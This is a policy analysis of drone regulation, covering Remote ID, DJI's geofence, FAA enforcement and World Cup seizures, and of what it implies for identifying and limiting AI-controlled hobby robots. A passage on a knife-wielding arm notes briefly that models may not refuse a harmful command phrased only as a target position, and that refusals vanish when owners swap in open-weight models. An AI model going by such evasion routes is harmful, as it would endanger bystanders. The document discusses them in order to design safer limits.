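| Of these, add-on module | 18.7 percent | 23.8 percent |

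These percentages show only what owners entered on a website, so they aren't compliance rates. A hobbyist who bought a drone with built-in Remote ID but never added its serial number counts as unequipped. Because one registration covers all of an owner's aircraft, someone who listed a new drone counts as equipped even if they also fly five old airplanes without Remote ID over a park. The percentages also leave out people who never registered.

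Many registered hobbyists also don't need Remote ID equipment. If 16 percent of registrants flew only in FRIAs, roughly the share in the FAA's survey of flying in 2024, and none of them had Remote ID, then 36 percent of the other registrants would have it. Light drones also affect the share. Self-described drone flyers in the survey flew an average of 0.64 drones under 0.55 pounds, out of about 1.5 aircraft. Some of them probably registered for a heavier drone that they no longer fly.

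The share with equipment can also rise without anyone buying a module, because registrations can fall. FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gives 371,334 recreational registrations in November 2025, and the latest FAA forecast gives about 323,000 for the end of that year. If the number with equipment had stayed at 139,166, the share would have risen to 37 percent using the November count, or 43 percent using the forecast.

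The forecast's figures also imply that the number of aircraft listed by recreational registrants rose only about 7 percent, from roughly 381,000 in 2024 to 407,000 in 2025. These totals are the average number of aircraft listed per registrant multiplied by the number of registrants. The average rose 30 percent, from 0.97 to 1.26, largely because the number of registrants fell from about 392,000 to 323,000. Hobbyists only have to list Remote ID equipment, so the average alone would make adoption look faster than the totals suggest.

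Rupprecht Law, the firm of the lawyer who argued Brennan's case, searched a separate FAA registry for aircraft from four manufacturers and found that 62 percent appeared not to comply. Most of these drones spray crops, so the result has little bearing on hobbyists. It also comes from registry entries.

To measure compliance with Remote ID, researchers would have to detect drones in some other way, such as with cameras or radar, and check what share of those required to broadcast were doing so. They would also need to weigh the drones or identify the models, because a 249-gram drone may legally fly without broadcasting.

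### Short range and faulty transmitters

Two-thirds of A50's messages came from within a mile of the sensors, and almost all the rest came from within 10 miles. The area within one mile is only a hundredth of the area within 10 miles, so if flights had been evenly spread and reception perfect, only about 1 percent of the messages would have come from within a mile. Many distant broadcasts were probably not received, though this was not a controlled range test and people may have flown more often near the sensors.

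The range greatly affects how many receivers a buyer needs. A city of 300 square miles would need at least 96 if each covered a radius of one mile. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the receivers for A50, estimates a range of about three nautical miles in cities and suburbs. At that range, about eight might be enough. Neither number allows for overlaps or tall buildings. The FAA set no minimum range or transmitting power, so manufacturers can comply with a weak signal.

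Manufacturers also certify their own drones, and SkySafe found in early 2024 that some had done it badly. The company examined drones' software, tested some drones in a controlled setting and compared the results with broadcasts its sensors had picked up. Skydio's drones did well. Half of the Autel drones that SkySafe's network detected sent serial numbers in the wrong format, and some reported negative heights. Some older Parrot and Autel models let pilots turn the signal off in an app. SkySafe picked up no signal from one EXO drone, although the FAA's website listed it as compliant.

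SkySafe has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these faults, and manufacturers may have corrected them since. Still, most are specific enough for an independent laboratory to check. A regulator could buy a few drones from ordinary shops each year and test them. This would cost less than leaving the police to discover faults such as nonexistent serial numbers.

In February 2024, DJI announced a change that stopped its Mini 3 and Mini 4 Pro from broadcasting Remote ID when they carried the standard battery, which keeps them under 250 grams. Hobbyists could legally fly them that way, but Part 107 pilots needed a heavier battery or a separate module. Studies based on Remote ID therefore probably miss many of the lightest drones. According to DroneXL, DJI made more than 96 percent of the drones that researchers detected in A83, so one company's software update can hide much of the traffic.

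Receivers also have no way to check whether a message is genuine. SkySafe points to a free program that broadcasts the positions of drones that don't exist. Someone could use it to waste police time, or copy a real serial number and make its owner appear to be flying a drone over a prison. Investigators should therefore look for other evidence, such as video or the drone's own flight record, before blaming the registered owner.

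### Police who had not heard of it

The FAA intended Remote ID largely for the police, but the state, local and tribal agencies that GAO contacted knew little about it. They told GAO that the FAA had not explained how to use it. One large city's police department had expected direct access to owners' details once the rule took effect, but it still had to request them from the FAA.

In January 2024, 25 FAA agents handled police requests for drone owners' names for the whole country, and they typically replied within 48 hours. Most drone flights end within 35 minutes, so the name was useful only for a later investigation. All seven police agencies that discussed this with GAO wanted the information immediately. GAO's interviewees were not a representative sample, but the shortage of agents affected every police force.

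GAO made four recommendations, and by mid-2026 it had marked two of them as implemented:

| Recommendation | Status, according to GAO |
|---|---|
| FAA should help police use Remote ID | Closed in 2026, after the FAA briefed officers and demonstrated an app at a conference in Virginia |
| FAA should plan a system for looking up owners | Closed in 2026; agencies in the Department of Homeland Security can use the system, but the Justice Department opted out |
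| Homeland Security should plan its own Remote ID app | Open; the department expected to finish by August 2025 and had not answered GAO's request for an update |
| FAA should find a way to provide live data over a network | Open; the FAA says the final Part 108 rule will address it |

A demonstration at one conference is weak evidence that officers elsewhere now know what to do. A regulator could easily check by calling a random sample of police stations and asking how they would trace a drone from its serial number.

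### Who would receive a robot's signal

A broadcast is worth requiring only if somebody nearby can receive it and needs the information. For AI-controlled hobby hardware, that depends mostly on where the machine is.

A rule requiring robots to broadcast their identity over Wi-Fi should exempt homes to protect privacy. The signal would pass through walls and could show a neighbor or a thief that the house contains an expensive robot and when it is running. The people within reach of the robot already know whose it is. Guests may want to know whether the AI is in control or whether someone is watching through the camera, but a light and a printed notice would be enough. The FAA also exempts indoor drone flights, though it does so because it regulates only the outdoor airspace.

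The FAA noted in its drone rule that some drones with built-in Remote ID may not take off indoors, where they can't get a satellite position. This could be a problem for robots that people use both indoors and outdoors, because one with the same design might not start inside.

A pedestrian knocked over by a humanoid robot wants to know who owns it and how to stop it. The pedestrian is close enough to read or photograph a number printed on the robot, which is rarely possible with a flying drone. Some American states already identify delivery robots this way. Virginia, which legalized them on sidewalks in 2017, requires a marker with the owner's name, contact details and an identification number.

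A radio signal could help identify a robot that left before anyone read its label, but only if a phone or a fixed receiver had recorded the signal. Copying the drone message would be a mistake because it includes the controller's position. An owner might control the robot from their living room, and the signal would then reveal their address to everyone the robot passed.

In a shared workshop with a dozen robot arms on the same network, someone may press "stop" on a laptop and halt the wrong one. Large matching numbers on each arm and in the software would prevent this, and a tag could list the owner's name and phone number. The members already know one another, so the loss of privacy is small.

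### Device numbers, agent IDs and logs

A device number identifies the machine but not the AI model controlling it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for the AI itself, attached to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Others could use the ID to find the system's safety certifications or someone who can shut it down. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most justified for systems that can have large effects, such as by making payments or contacting people.

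A later paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025), makes the idea more specific by describing credentials that show which person authorized an AI agent and what it may do. Such credentials would be useful for a robot that has to deal with other people's systems. If a hobbyist sends a robot to collect a parcel from the lobby of an apartment building, the electronic door lock has to check whether a resident sent it and whether the permission covers the lobby at that hour. The robot's serial number doesn't show either. Many electronic locks already record who comes in, so an agent credential would reveal little more about the resident.

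An agent ID would be much less useful after an accident. It might show which model was connected, but not what commands the model sent. The robot might also have been running a program that a model wrote a week earlier. Owners of open-weight models can give them any name. A digital signature can prove who issued an ID, but not that the model it names is controlling the robot.

One way to answer those questions is to keep a log on the robot. Winfield and Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The EU has adopted a narrow version of this idea. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require machines with self-evolving control software to record how their safety software makes decisions and keep the data for a year. This requirement probably wouldn't cover a hobby arm whose model stopped learning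 before installation.

The cost of storage is not an obstacle. If a six-servo arm recorded each motor's target and measured position 50 times a second, using two bytes per number, it would produce 6 × 2 × 2 × 50, or 1,200 bytes a second. At an hour of use a day, a year of movement data would take up about 1.6 gigabytes. Camera images need much more space. Five compressed images a second, at 50 kilobytes each, would take up 900 megabytes an hour.

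The software could keep requests, model outputs and motor data for several months but erase images after a few minutes, unless someone presses the emergency stop or the arm hits something. The requests still need protection, since people may mention their health or their children when they talk to a robot.

The owner could delete or edit the log after an accident. The software could make this detectable by sending an outside service a short digital fingerprint calculated from each day's log. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it won't match if the owner later changes the file. If the owner deletes the log, the fingerprint still shows that it existed, and a court can ask why it is missing.

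American law on cars offers a reasonable rule for access. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's crash recorder belongs to the owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent or a court order to retrieve it. Under a similar rule, a guest with a burned hand could get the robot's log through the owner's consent or a court order, without letting the manufacturer or the police monitor the kitchen continuously.

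| Record | Question it answers | Main privacy cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device number | Whose machine is this? | Other people can track the robot and its owner | The owner can remove it |
| Agent ID | Which AI system is acting, and for whom? | Companies learn what the robot does | An owner can give a local model a false name |
| Log on the device | What did the person, the model and the motors do? | It records life inside the home | The owner can delete it |

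### Where the privacy cost is worth paying

For a small arm on a desk, the log is the only one of the three worth having. Kit software could keep one by default but let the owner turn it off, because the arm is unlikely to hurt anyone seriously. The case for a mandatory log is stronger for an arm that works with heat or blades.

Any robot that can walk or drive in public should carry a visible number. The manufacturer could run a web page where anyone can enter the number and message the owner without learning the owner's name. If the robot injures someone, the police could ask the manufacturer for the owner's contact details, which it would already have from activation. A person who builds a rover from loose parts has no manufacturer, but a hobby club could run the same service. People who want to avoid identification would leave the number off, as they leave Remote ID off a home-built drone.

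A regulator should require a radio signal only if there is evidence that robots often leave before anyone can read their labels. Any such signal should carry a number that changes on every trip, with a digital signature so that strangers can't fake it. Only the manufacturer or the club could connect the numbers to an owner. The signal should omit the owner's position and switch off indoors.

Agent IDs make sense when a robot uses someone else's system to open a door, spend money or enter a building. The owner of that system can refuse robots without an ID, so the requirement may not need a new law. A robot that only stacks blocks on a desk should not need an ID.

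Visible labels would also be easier to check than Remote ID. Researchers could watch a few busy streets for a week and count the robots with and without a readable number. They should also enter some of the numbers on the web page to see whether anyone replies. That service and the instructions for the police should be in place before the labels become compulsory.

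## Building limits into the product

Labels and radio signals help people find an owner after something has gone wrong. A manufacturer can also program a device so that it won't do certain things. For about a decade, most camera drones in the United States had such a limit, which kept them out of the airspace around many airports and prisons. No American law required it. DJI, the dominant manufacturer, introduced it in 2013 and replaced it with a warning in January 2025.

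### How DJI's geofence worked

Geofencing is meant to keep a drone out of restricted zones. In the system described in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015), the drone found its position by GPS and compared it with a stored map of these zones. If it was in or near one, the app warned the pilot, and the drone would not take off there or fly in.

The response depended on the type of zone. A DJI map of Washington, D.C., reproduced in Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, used red for no-fly zones and blue for zones that pilots could enter with authorization. An update announced in November 2015 added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires. It also let pilots with a verified account unlock some zones themselves, using a phone number and a credit card. For the strictest zones, they had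 to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. According to DroneXL (2025), DJI had staff processing these requests around the clock.

In February 2019, after the Gatwick shutdown, DJI also changed its zones around European airports to a three-dimensional bow-tie shape (Ricci 2022, *No Drone Zones*). A circle is easier to program, but it blocks areas beside an airport that airplanes rarely cross.

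### How the public came to rely on it

In August 2015 the Department of Homeland Security issued an alert after drones flew close to airliners at Kennedy airport on three consecutive days. Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in America. The proposal stalled, but Leswing suggested this might not matter because manufacturers seemed willing to solve the problem themselves. Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports* points out that the FAA never required them to.

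DJI, whose market share Ricci put at 74 percent, sold so many drones that its decision worked almost like a national rule. The geofence even covered drones under 250 grams, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas*. Hobbyists don't have to register those drones or broadcast Remote ID from them, so the geofence was the only federal airspace limit many beginners ever encountered.

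Security teams also found the restriction useful. A former member of a counter-drone team wrote in Commercial UAV News about "dozens and dozens of times" when the team detected a DJI drone inside airspace it was protecting. The pilot would switch the drone off and on, trying to work out why the motors wouldn't start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot and explain the restriction before the drone left the ground.

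The same writer insisted that the zones had never really prevented a flight, because a pilot could get an unlocking code or get around the software. Both observations can be true. The block did little against a determined pilot, but it stopped people who didn't know about a restriction, when they needed to know.

Ricci, then a law student, doubted that manufacturers would pay for geofencing without government pressure. He suggested an industry agreement, like the one under which gene-synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, but preferred an FAA mandate. He worried mainly that companies would never adopt geofencing, and said less about what would happen if the largest one adopted it and later dropped it.

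### Why DJI replaced blocks with warnings

On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced its own flight zones in the United States with FAA data and turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* explains that pilots now get an alert and decide whether to continue. DJI had made a similar change in parts of Europe in 2024, using data from national aviation authorities.

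DJI defended the change in a statement that week, describing the geofence as an educational tool and arguing that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight. It added that in more than a decade, regulators had chosen measures such as Remote ID over mandatory geofencing. DJI also complained that pilots could get almost instant FAA approval through an automated system called LAANC, but then had to wait for DJI to approve the same flight, which was worst for emergency services. And it said its airport zones, drawn from an international template, didn't always match the FAA's maps.

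The complaint about double approval is convincing. ASSURE's A50 study matched 179 of the 335 flights inside Daytona Beach's airport grid to a LAANC approval. A block covering the whole grid would have held up at least those 179 flights, even though the FAA had already allowed them. But DJI could have let an FAA approval unlock the drone automatically. Instead, it corrected its map and removed the blocks at the same time, although the mismatch with FAA data justified only correcting the map.

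DJI also no longer needs staff to review requests day and night, though according to DroneXL, the company says cost was not a primary consideration. DJI denied any link to the possible US ban on its products.

Temporary restrictions also make a hard block difficult. In January 2026 the FAA extended a 3,000-foot no-fly zone to the buildings and "mobile assets" of immigration agencies. It later rescinded that version and dropped the threat of penalties, according to 404 Media's *FAA Scraps Civil and Criminal Penalties for Flying Drones Near ICE Vehicles*. A drone could follow such a rule automatically only if the government kept publishing the location of its vehicles. Even for ordinary zones, pilots have to connect to the internet and update the app to keep the map current.

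### Nobody has measured the effect

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy chief, disagreed with the company. In a post quoted in Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, he wrote that there was "substantial evidence over the years" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He expected the change to matter most for pilots who knew little about airspace. Schulman had seen the system from the inside, but a regulator can't tell from his statement how many flights the blocks prevented.

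DJI's main evidence on the other side was that Europe had shown "no evidence of increased risk" since the change there, but it gave no counts. The phrase would be true if nobody had looked, as well as if somebody had compared flights carefully and found no difference.

ASSURE predicted that more drones would enter restricted areas, but its receivers stopped collecting data in November 2024, two months before the American change. A50 therefore covers only flights made while the blocks were in force, and the blocks evidently failed to stop many of them. Both drones that the team detected during the flight restrictions for the VIP visit to Indianapolis were DJI models. Perhaps the map didn't include the restriction, or perhaps the pilots had unlocked their drones, as police would have done. The collision with the firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles also happened under the old system, four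 days before DJI changed it.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same places before and after the change. The follow-up project, A83, collected data throughout 2025 but at different sites. The FAA's sighting reports show no obvious surge, but they are too unreliable to settle the question.

DJI could easily have run a fair test by removing the blocks in half the states, chosen at random, six months before the rest. Suppose receivers near the old zones had counted 100 flights a month inside them in each group of states before the test. If the count then rose to 150 where DJI had removed the blocks and to 110 where it had not, the removal would account for about 40 of the 50 extra flights. A regulator that depends on a voluntary safety feature should ask for this kind of trial before the company withdraws the feature.

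### Europe's warning and India's lock

The European Union does have a mandate, but it requires only a warning. Since January 2024, new drones in the main consumer classes above 250 grams have had to include "geo-awareness". The drone must accept official data on restricted zones, alert the pilot when it is about to enter one, and report when its position signal is too poor for this to work. Manufacturers may also block the drone from entering, provided the block doesn't interfere with safe control and the pilot can see why the drone has stopped. DJI's 2024 change therefore brought its drones closer to what European law requires.

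Each country has to publish its zones in a common digital format, so the warnings can be no more accurate than the national data. The rule also leaves out home-built drones, which carry no class label. The EU handles most of them by restricting where they fly. Unless they are very light, they have to stay well away from uninvolved people and built-up areas. This restriction is sensible because a builder can pick an empty field more easily than certify software.

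India adopted much stricter rules, which took effect in December 2018 and applied a scheme called "no permission, no take-off" to all but the smallest drones. Before each flight, the pilot used an online platform, Digital Sky, to request permission for a place and time. If the government agreed, the platform issued a digitally signed file. The drone would not start its motors until it had verified the signature.

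Indian drones had to be locked until a server gave permission to fly, whereas DJI's drones could fly anywhere outside a listed zone. The Indian scheme therefore needed a reliable platform and drones with the right hardware, but most drones already in the country had no such lock. In January 2020 the government invited owners of non-compliant drones to declare them. In August 2021 it replaced the system with the Drone Rules 2021, which let people fly without permission at low altitude across most of the country. The new rules no longer required the lock, but they let the government require it later with at least six months' notice.

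India's lock would have applied over an empty field as well as beside a runway, so it would have been expensive to run for the little danger it could prevent in most places. Like China's activation check, such a lock misses home-built drones, and determined owners can remove it from ready-made ones.

### Four places to limit a robot

A company can limit an AI-controlled robot at several points between the owner's request and the motors. The model can refuse the request. If the model runs on a provider's server, the provider can check its inputs and outputs. The robot's firmware, the software stored on its circuit boards, can reject a command. The robot's physical design can make some movements impossible.

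| Limit | What it stops best | Who can change it | After a swap to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's refusals | Openly harmful requests | The developer, or anyone who can retrain a downloaded model | Lost, unless the new model has its own |
| Checks on the provider's server | Harmful requests the model missed; patterns across a long session | The provider, for every customer at once | Lost if the model runs on the owner's computer |
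| Robot's firmware | Excessive speed or force; entry into a forbidden area | The manufacturer, by an update; a skilled owner | Remains |
| Physical design | Hard blows, crushing, reaching too far | Anyone with tools and spare parts | Remains |

The first two limits deal with what a request means, so only they can distinguish handing someone a cup from throwing it at them. They are also the ones an owner can lose without noticing. Small imitation models have no refusals, because they learned only to copy movements.

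Tests of language models controlling robots have shown that the models don't reliably refuse even plainly bad requests. Server checks can catch some of these failures, and a provider can correct a dangerous mistake overnight or withdraw a customer's account. But none of these measures affects a saved program that the robot runs by itself.

Firmware can't detect the purpose of a movement, but it can apply the same speed limit to every command, whichever model or person sent it. It can also keep a robot arm within a small geofence, such as a boundary 10 centimeters inside the edge of the table. A drone's geofence map has to be updated when airspace restrictions change, but this one stays accurate as long as nobody moves the arm. Designers also need to decide what the robot does when it reaches a limit. If an arm freezes with its gripper closed on a finger, it will keep squeezing, so the gripper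 should open or go slack.

A physical limit has to match the hazard. A weak power supply reduces how hard an arm can hit, but hobby servos are geared down so far that a slow joint can still squeeze hard with little power. To prevent crushing, the manufacturer needs a weaker motor or a clutch that slips.

### A knife, a parcel and a child

Suppose a hobbyist attaches a craft knife to a desktop robot arm and tells it to open a parcel. While the arm is cutting the tape, the hobbyist's six-year-old reaches for the box.

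The request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. A good model might detect the child in the camera image and wait, but a large model can take a second or more to respond to an image, and the child's hand may arrive in that time. Refusals would be more useful if an older sister told the arm to poke her brother with the knife. Most current models would probably refuse that command, but they would be less likely to refuse if she gave them only a position to move to, because the command would no longer mention him.

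The provider's server could run a second check on the whole session. It might detect that the arm is holding a blade near a child and require an adult to confirm each cut. This would help with both the accident and the sister's request, as long as the connection was fast enough and the camera had a clear view.

If the hobbyist then switches to an open-weight vision-language-action model to save on subscription fees and trains it on 50 demonstrations of opening parcels, both limits are gone. The hobbyist didn't intend to remove a safeguard and may not realize that one existed.

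The firmware still works. If its sensors detect the hand, the distance the knife travels before stopping is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the arm's speed, *t* is the delay before it starts braking and *a* is how quickly it slows down. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 meters per second squared, an arm moving at 1 meter per second needs 35 centimeters to stop, which is most of a small arm's reach. At a quarter of that speed it needs about 4 centimeters. A speed limit is therefore far more effective than it first appears, because the braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

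The lower speed still may not save the child's finger, because the arm takes 0.225 seconds to stop and a hand moving at 1 meter per second covers about 22 centimeters in that time. The firmware also needs to be set for a knife before it can choose the lower speed. The hobbyist could do this in a menu, but people forget, so a tool holder with a chip that identifies the blade would be more dependable.

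Limiting the arm's force wouldn't help much either, since a sharp blade cuts skin at a small fraction of the 140 newtons that the factory specification allows for a trapped hand. The best protection is a parcel cutter with its blade at the back of a slot too narrow for a finger. The arm could open the parcel with this cutter whichever model controlled it, and neither the accident nor the sister's request would be likely to cause a serious cut. The owner can still swap the craft knife back in, but has to do it by hand and knows what has changed.

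### Printers that must refuse gun parts

Two American states have recently passed laws that test how far governments can go in requiring hobby equipment to block certain uses. New York's law, signed in May 2026, will require 3D printers to block the printing of firearm parts. California followed in September. Both laws are relevant to robot builders because many of them print their robots' frames at home.

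The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) requires that a printer not start any job until software has checked that the file would not produce a firearm or an illegal part. Its definition of a printer includes machines that cut material away from an object by following a digital design. Read literally, this could cover a hobby robot arm that carves foam with a rotary tool.

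A working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, the state then has nine months to write rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If the group decides that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group changes its mind. Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can sue sellers once the ban applies, and companies in the gun industry face a penalty of $5,000 per product. Businesses with both state and federal firearms licenses can apply to buy an unrestricted printer.

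The sales ban in California's law, AB 2047, depends on ASTM International, which publishes technical standards. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has issued a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to publish requirements, and the ban starts a year later. If no standard exists by July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking. The final text is in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026). Earlier versions, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), would have banned the sale of printers without blocking technology from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns.

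Stevenson (2026) concludes in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, an article for the printing trade, that the law will have no effect because reliable detection is impossible and ASTM will never publish a standard. That may be too confident, since companies that sell detection software have an obvious reason to help write a standard.

Supporters of the laws point to the growth in homemade guns. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers*, writes that American police reported recovering about 1,600 in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023, though the figures don't show how many were printed. Everytown, a gun-control group that backed the California bill, cites 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns found in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. A vendor of shape-matching software told Lieb that the technology was ready. Farrar argues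 in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that a block doesn't have to be perfect if the inconvenience discourages most people, which is the best argument for the laws. DJI's geofence seems to have worked in much the same way.

Opponents doubt that the software can recognize a gun part. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Lieb that harmless pipes could resemble gun parts and that an S-shaped wall hook could resemble a device that converts a weapon to automatic fire. If the check runs on a remote server, it also exposes people's private designs. *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) urges other states not to copy the law before New York's rules have taken effect. Schneier, in *3D Printer Surveillance*, sympathizes with the goal but compares the method to copy protection, which also tries to stop a general-purpose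 computer from doing one particular thing. The head of a printing trade association told Lieb "it's not going to work," even though the association supports both laws.

False alarms would be a problem even with good software, because gun parts are presumably a tiny share of what people print. Suppose owners submit 10 million print jobs and 100 of them are gun parts. Software that blocks 95 percent of the gun parts and one in 1,000 harmless jobs would stop 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless jobs. A robot builder whose gripper bracket was blocked would need a quick way to appeal, and neither law provides one.

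Some states regulate the person instead of the printer. Washington considered a blocking requirement in January 2026, according to Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers* (2026), but the law its governor signed in March bans using printers and computer-controlled milling machines to make certain firearms, and targets the design files. Colorado banned printing guns in May, as News From The States' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports. These laws can't stop someone from printing a gun part at home, but they don't interfere with printing harmless objects such as wall hooks.

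### Choosing limits a machine can check

Built-in limits differ in how much the device has to infer. A speed limit compares the drone's measured speed with a set maximum. A geofenced drone can locate itself accurately, but it depends on someone else's map and can't detect whether the pilot has permission. A 3D printer has to infer an object's purpose from its shape, and an AI model has to infer what a person wants from a few words. The more a limit depends on inference, the more lawful activity it blocks and the easier it is to get around.

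A law should therefore require limits mainly in the firmware and physical design of finished robots and full kits. These products should ship with speed and force set low enough for use around people, and with an emergency stop that cannot be overridden. The owner could raise the speed and force settings by holding down a button on the robot, and they should return to the safe values after about an hour. The button would spare owners the wait for a company's approval that annoyed DJI's customers, and it would make it harder for a guest or a stranger on the internet to loosen the limits remotely.

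Refusals and server checks are worth encouraging, but a law that relied mainly on them would fail as soon as an owner downloaded another model. A regulator could ask providers to publish how often their checks block harmless robot commands, so that customers can judge how much the checks interfere with legitimate use.

For an arm built from loose parts, the most practical step is to make the safe setting the default. Many hobby servos store a force limit in memory. A supplier could ship them with a low limit, and the assembly guide could have builders leave it there until they finish testing. Any builder could raise the limit, but most who just want the arm to work would have no reason to.

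The law should also require companies to keep the limits they advertise. In one night, a manufacturer can update its firmware to loosen the limits on every robot it has sold, as DJI did with its drones. The law could require the company to give six months' notice of such an update and include its injury and near-miss figures. It could also let the regulator delay the update for half the robots.

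## Enforcing against users and restricting supply

Some people break safety rules however carefully a company designs its product. The FAA used to deal with most careless drone pilots by explaining the rules, but since January 2026 it has had to take legal action in most cases. Over roughly the same period, the US government made foreign drones harder to import, and Beijing banned private drone ownership. Very few pilots are penalized even now, and the limits on supply have little to do with how safely hobbyists fly.

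### From counseling to fines

Before 2026, an FAA investigator could close a careless drone pilot's case with a "compliance action", such as a conversation or training, if the pilot was willing and able to follow the rules. The agency kept fines for more serious cases. Between October 2022 and June 2024, the FAA (2024) proposed $341,413 in fines against 27 people, an average of about $12,600. The largest fine it described, $32,700, was for flying a drone so close to a sheriff's helicopter in Florida that the helicopter's pilot had to stop searching for a burglary suspect. In 2024 Congress raised the maximum fine to $75,000 per violation.

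A proposed fine can shrink before it is paid, as Raphael Pirker's did from $10,000 to $1,100. The FAA (2026) reported that it had imposed fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025. In 2025 it also took action against the certificates of eight remote pilots, including one whose drone became entangled with a paraglider and forced an emergency landing. Most hobbyists have no certificate to lose, so a fine is the main penalty the FAA can use against them.

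These cases take a long time. The $36,770 fine was for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire in April 2023, but it appears in the FAA's account of its enforcement in 2025. An investigator has to write a report, a manager reviews it, and the agency's lawyers check the evidence before sending the pilot a notice.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered full enforcement of the drone laws. The FAA responded on January 21, 2026, with a bulletin requiring its staff to take legal action when a drone flight endangers the public, violates an airspace restriction or furthers another crime. According to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations* (2026), the bulletin covers hobbyists too, while the policy it replaced applied only to certificated remote pilots.

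The bulletin gave the same lawyers more cases, so in April the FAA added a faster way to settle them, the Drone Expedited and Targeted Enforcement Response program (DETER) (Federal Register, 2026). The FAA sends a first-time violator a notice that states the offense and a reduced penalty. Within 10 days of the date on the notice, the pilot must sign it, complete any corrective action, and either pay the fine or hand over the certificate. This ends the case, but the violation goes on record, and the pilot gives up every right to appeal and can't use the program again.

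DETER excludes cases involving alcohol or drugs, weapons, unrelated crimes and especially serious misconduct. It also excludes violations of one type of temporary flight restriction, the type that protects the president and similar officials. A hobbyist who strays into the restricted area around a football stadium may therefore still qualify. *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions* (2026), which the airport executives' group AAAE wrote for its members, lists violations of temporary flight restrictions as excluded without limiting the exclusion to that type.

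A quick, small penalty is probably better for everyone than a large one two years later, but DETER has two unfair features. The FAA chooses where and when it applies, so two beginners can make the same mistake on the same day and only one gets the discount. The notice also doesn't list every possible violation, and the FAA may add more if the pilot chooses the ordinary process. Someone with a good defense may sign anyway, since ten days is not long to find a lawyer.

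It is also unclear whether counseling had failed. To find out, the FAA would need to compare how often counseled pilots and fined pilots broke the rules again. In its announcements, it reports the number of penalties, which rises when the agency steps up enforcement, even if pilots behave no better.

### How rare a fine is

The FAA estimates from its survey of registrants that drones made 38.4 million flights in 2024. If the totals for 2023 and 2025 were similar, pilots made about 115 million flights in the three years covered by the 18 published fines, or about 6.4 million flights per fine.

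The chance that a violation leads to punishment is the number of violations punished divided by the number committed, and nobody has counted how many are committed. The figure above doesn't measure that chance, because many of those flights broke no rule. The 18 fines also leave out warnings, certificate actions, unfinished cases, and criminal prosecutions such as the one that followed the collision with a firefighting aircraft.

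For a sense of scale, suppose 1 percent of flights break a rule seriously enough to deserve a fine. That would be 384,000 violations a year, compared with an average of six published fines, or one fine per 64,000 violations. If the share were 10 percent, it would be one fine per 640,000. Neither share is absurd, since 13 percent of the flights measured in ASSURE's A50 study reached 500 feet or more, although some of those pilots may have had permission.

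At a rate of one fine per 64,000 violations, even a fine of $36,770 averages only 57 cents per violation. Doubling the fine would raise the average to $1.15, which would hardly deter a pilot who knew the odds. Finding more of the pilots would matter much more, and in the summer of 2026 the government tried to find them around a few dozen sites.

### Seizures at the World Cup

The United States hosted 78 World Cup matches in 11 cities in June and July 2026. On match days the FAA closed the airspace within three nautical miles of each stadium, up to 3,000 feet, to all aircraft without specific authorization. Smaller zones covered the fan festivals. Pilots who flew drones into these zones risked a fine of up to $100,000, criminal charges and the loss of the drone (Shepardson, 2026, *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites*, Reuters).

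*FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026) reports that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the zones. If both counts cover the same period, agents seized about 44 percent of the drones they detected. That is far higher than one in 64,000, although a seizure is not a fine and some drones surely went undetected. The rate was higher because of the sensors and the teams waiting on the ground.

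Arrests were much rarer than seizures. Shepardson reports "several" arrests nationwide. According to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026), officials in Kansas City had detected 22 drones and seized 16 by the second week, and issued at least five federal criminal citations. Agents around Dallas seized more than 90 drones, and the FBI filed a criminal complaint against at least one person, who faces up to three years in prison. The pilots there often didn't know about the restrictions, according to FedScoop's *Drones in Dallas* (2026). In Houston, prosecutors charged a 26-year-old who was allegedly trying to film a church (Skores, *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, 2026).

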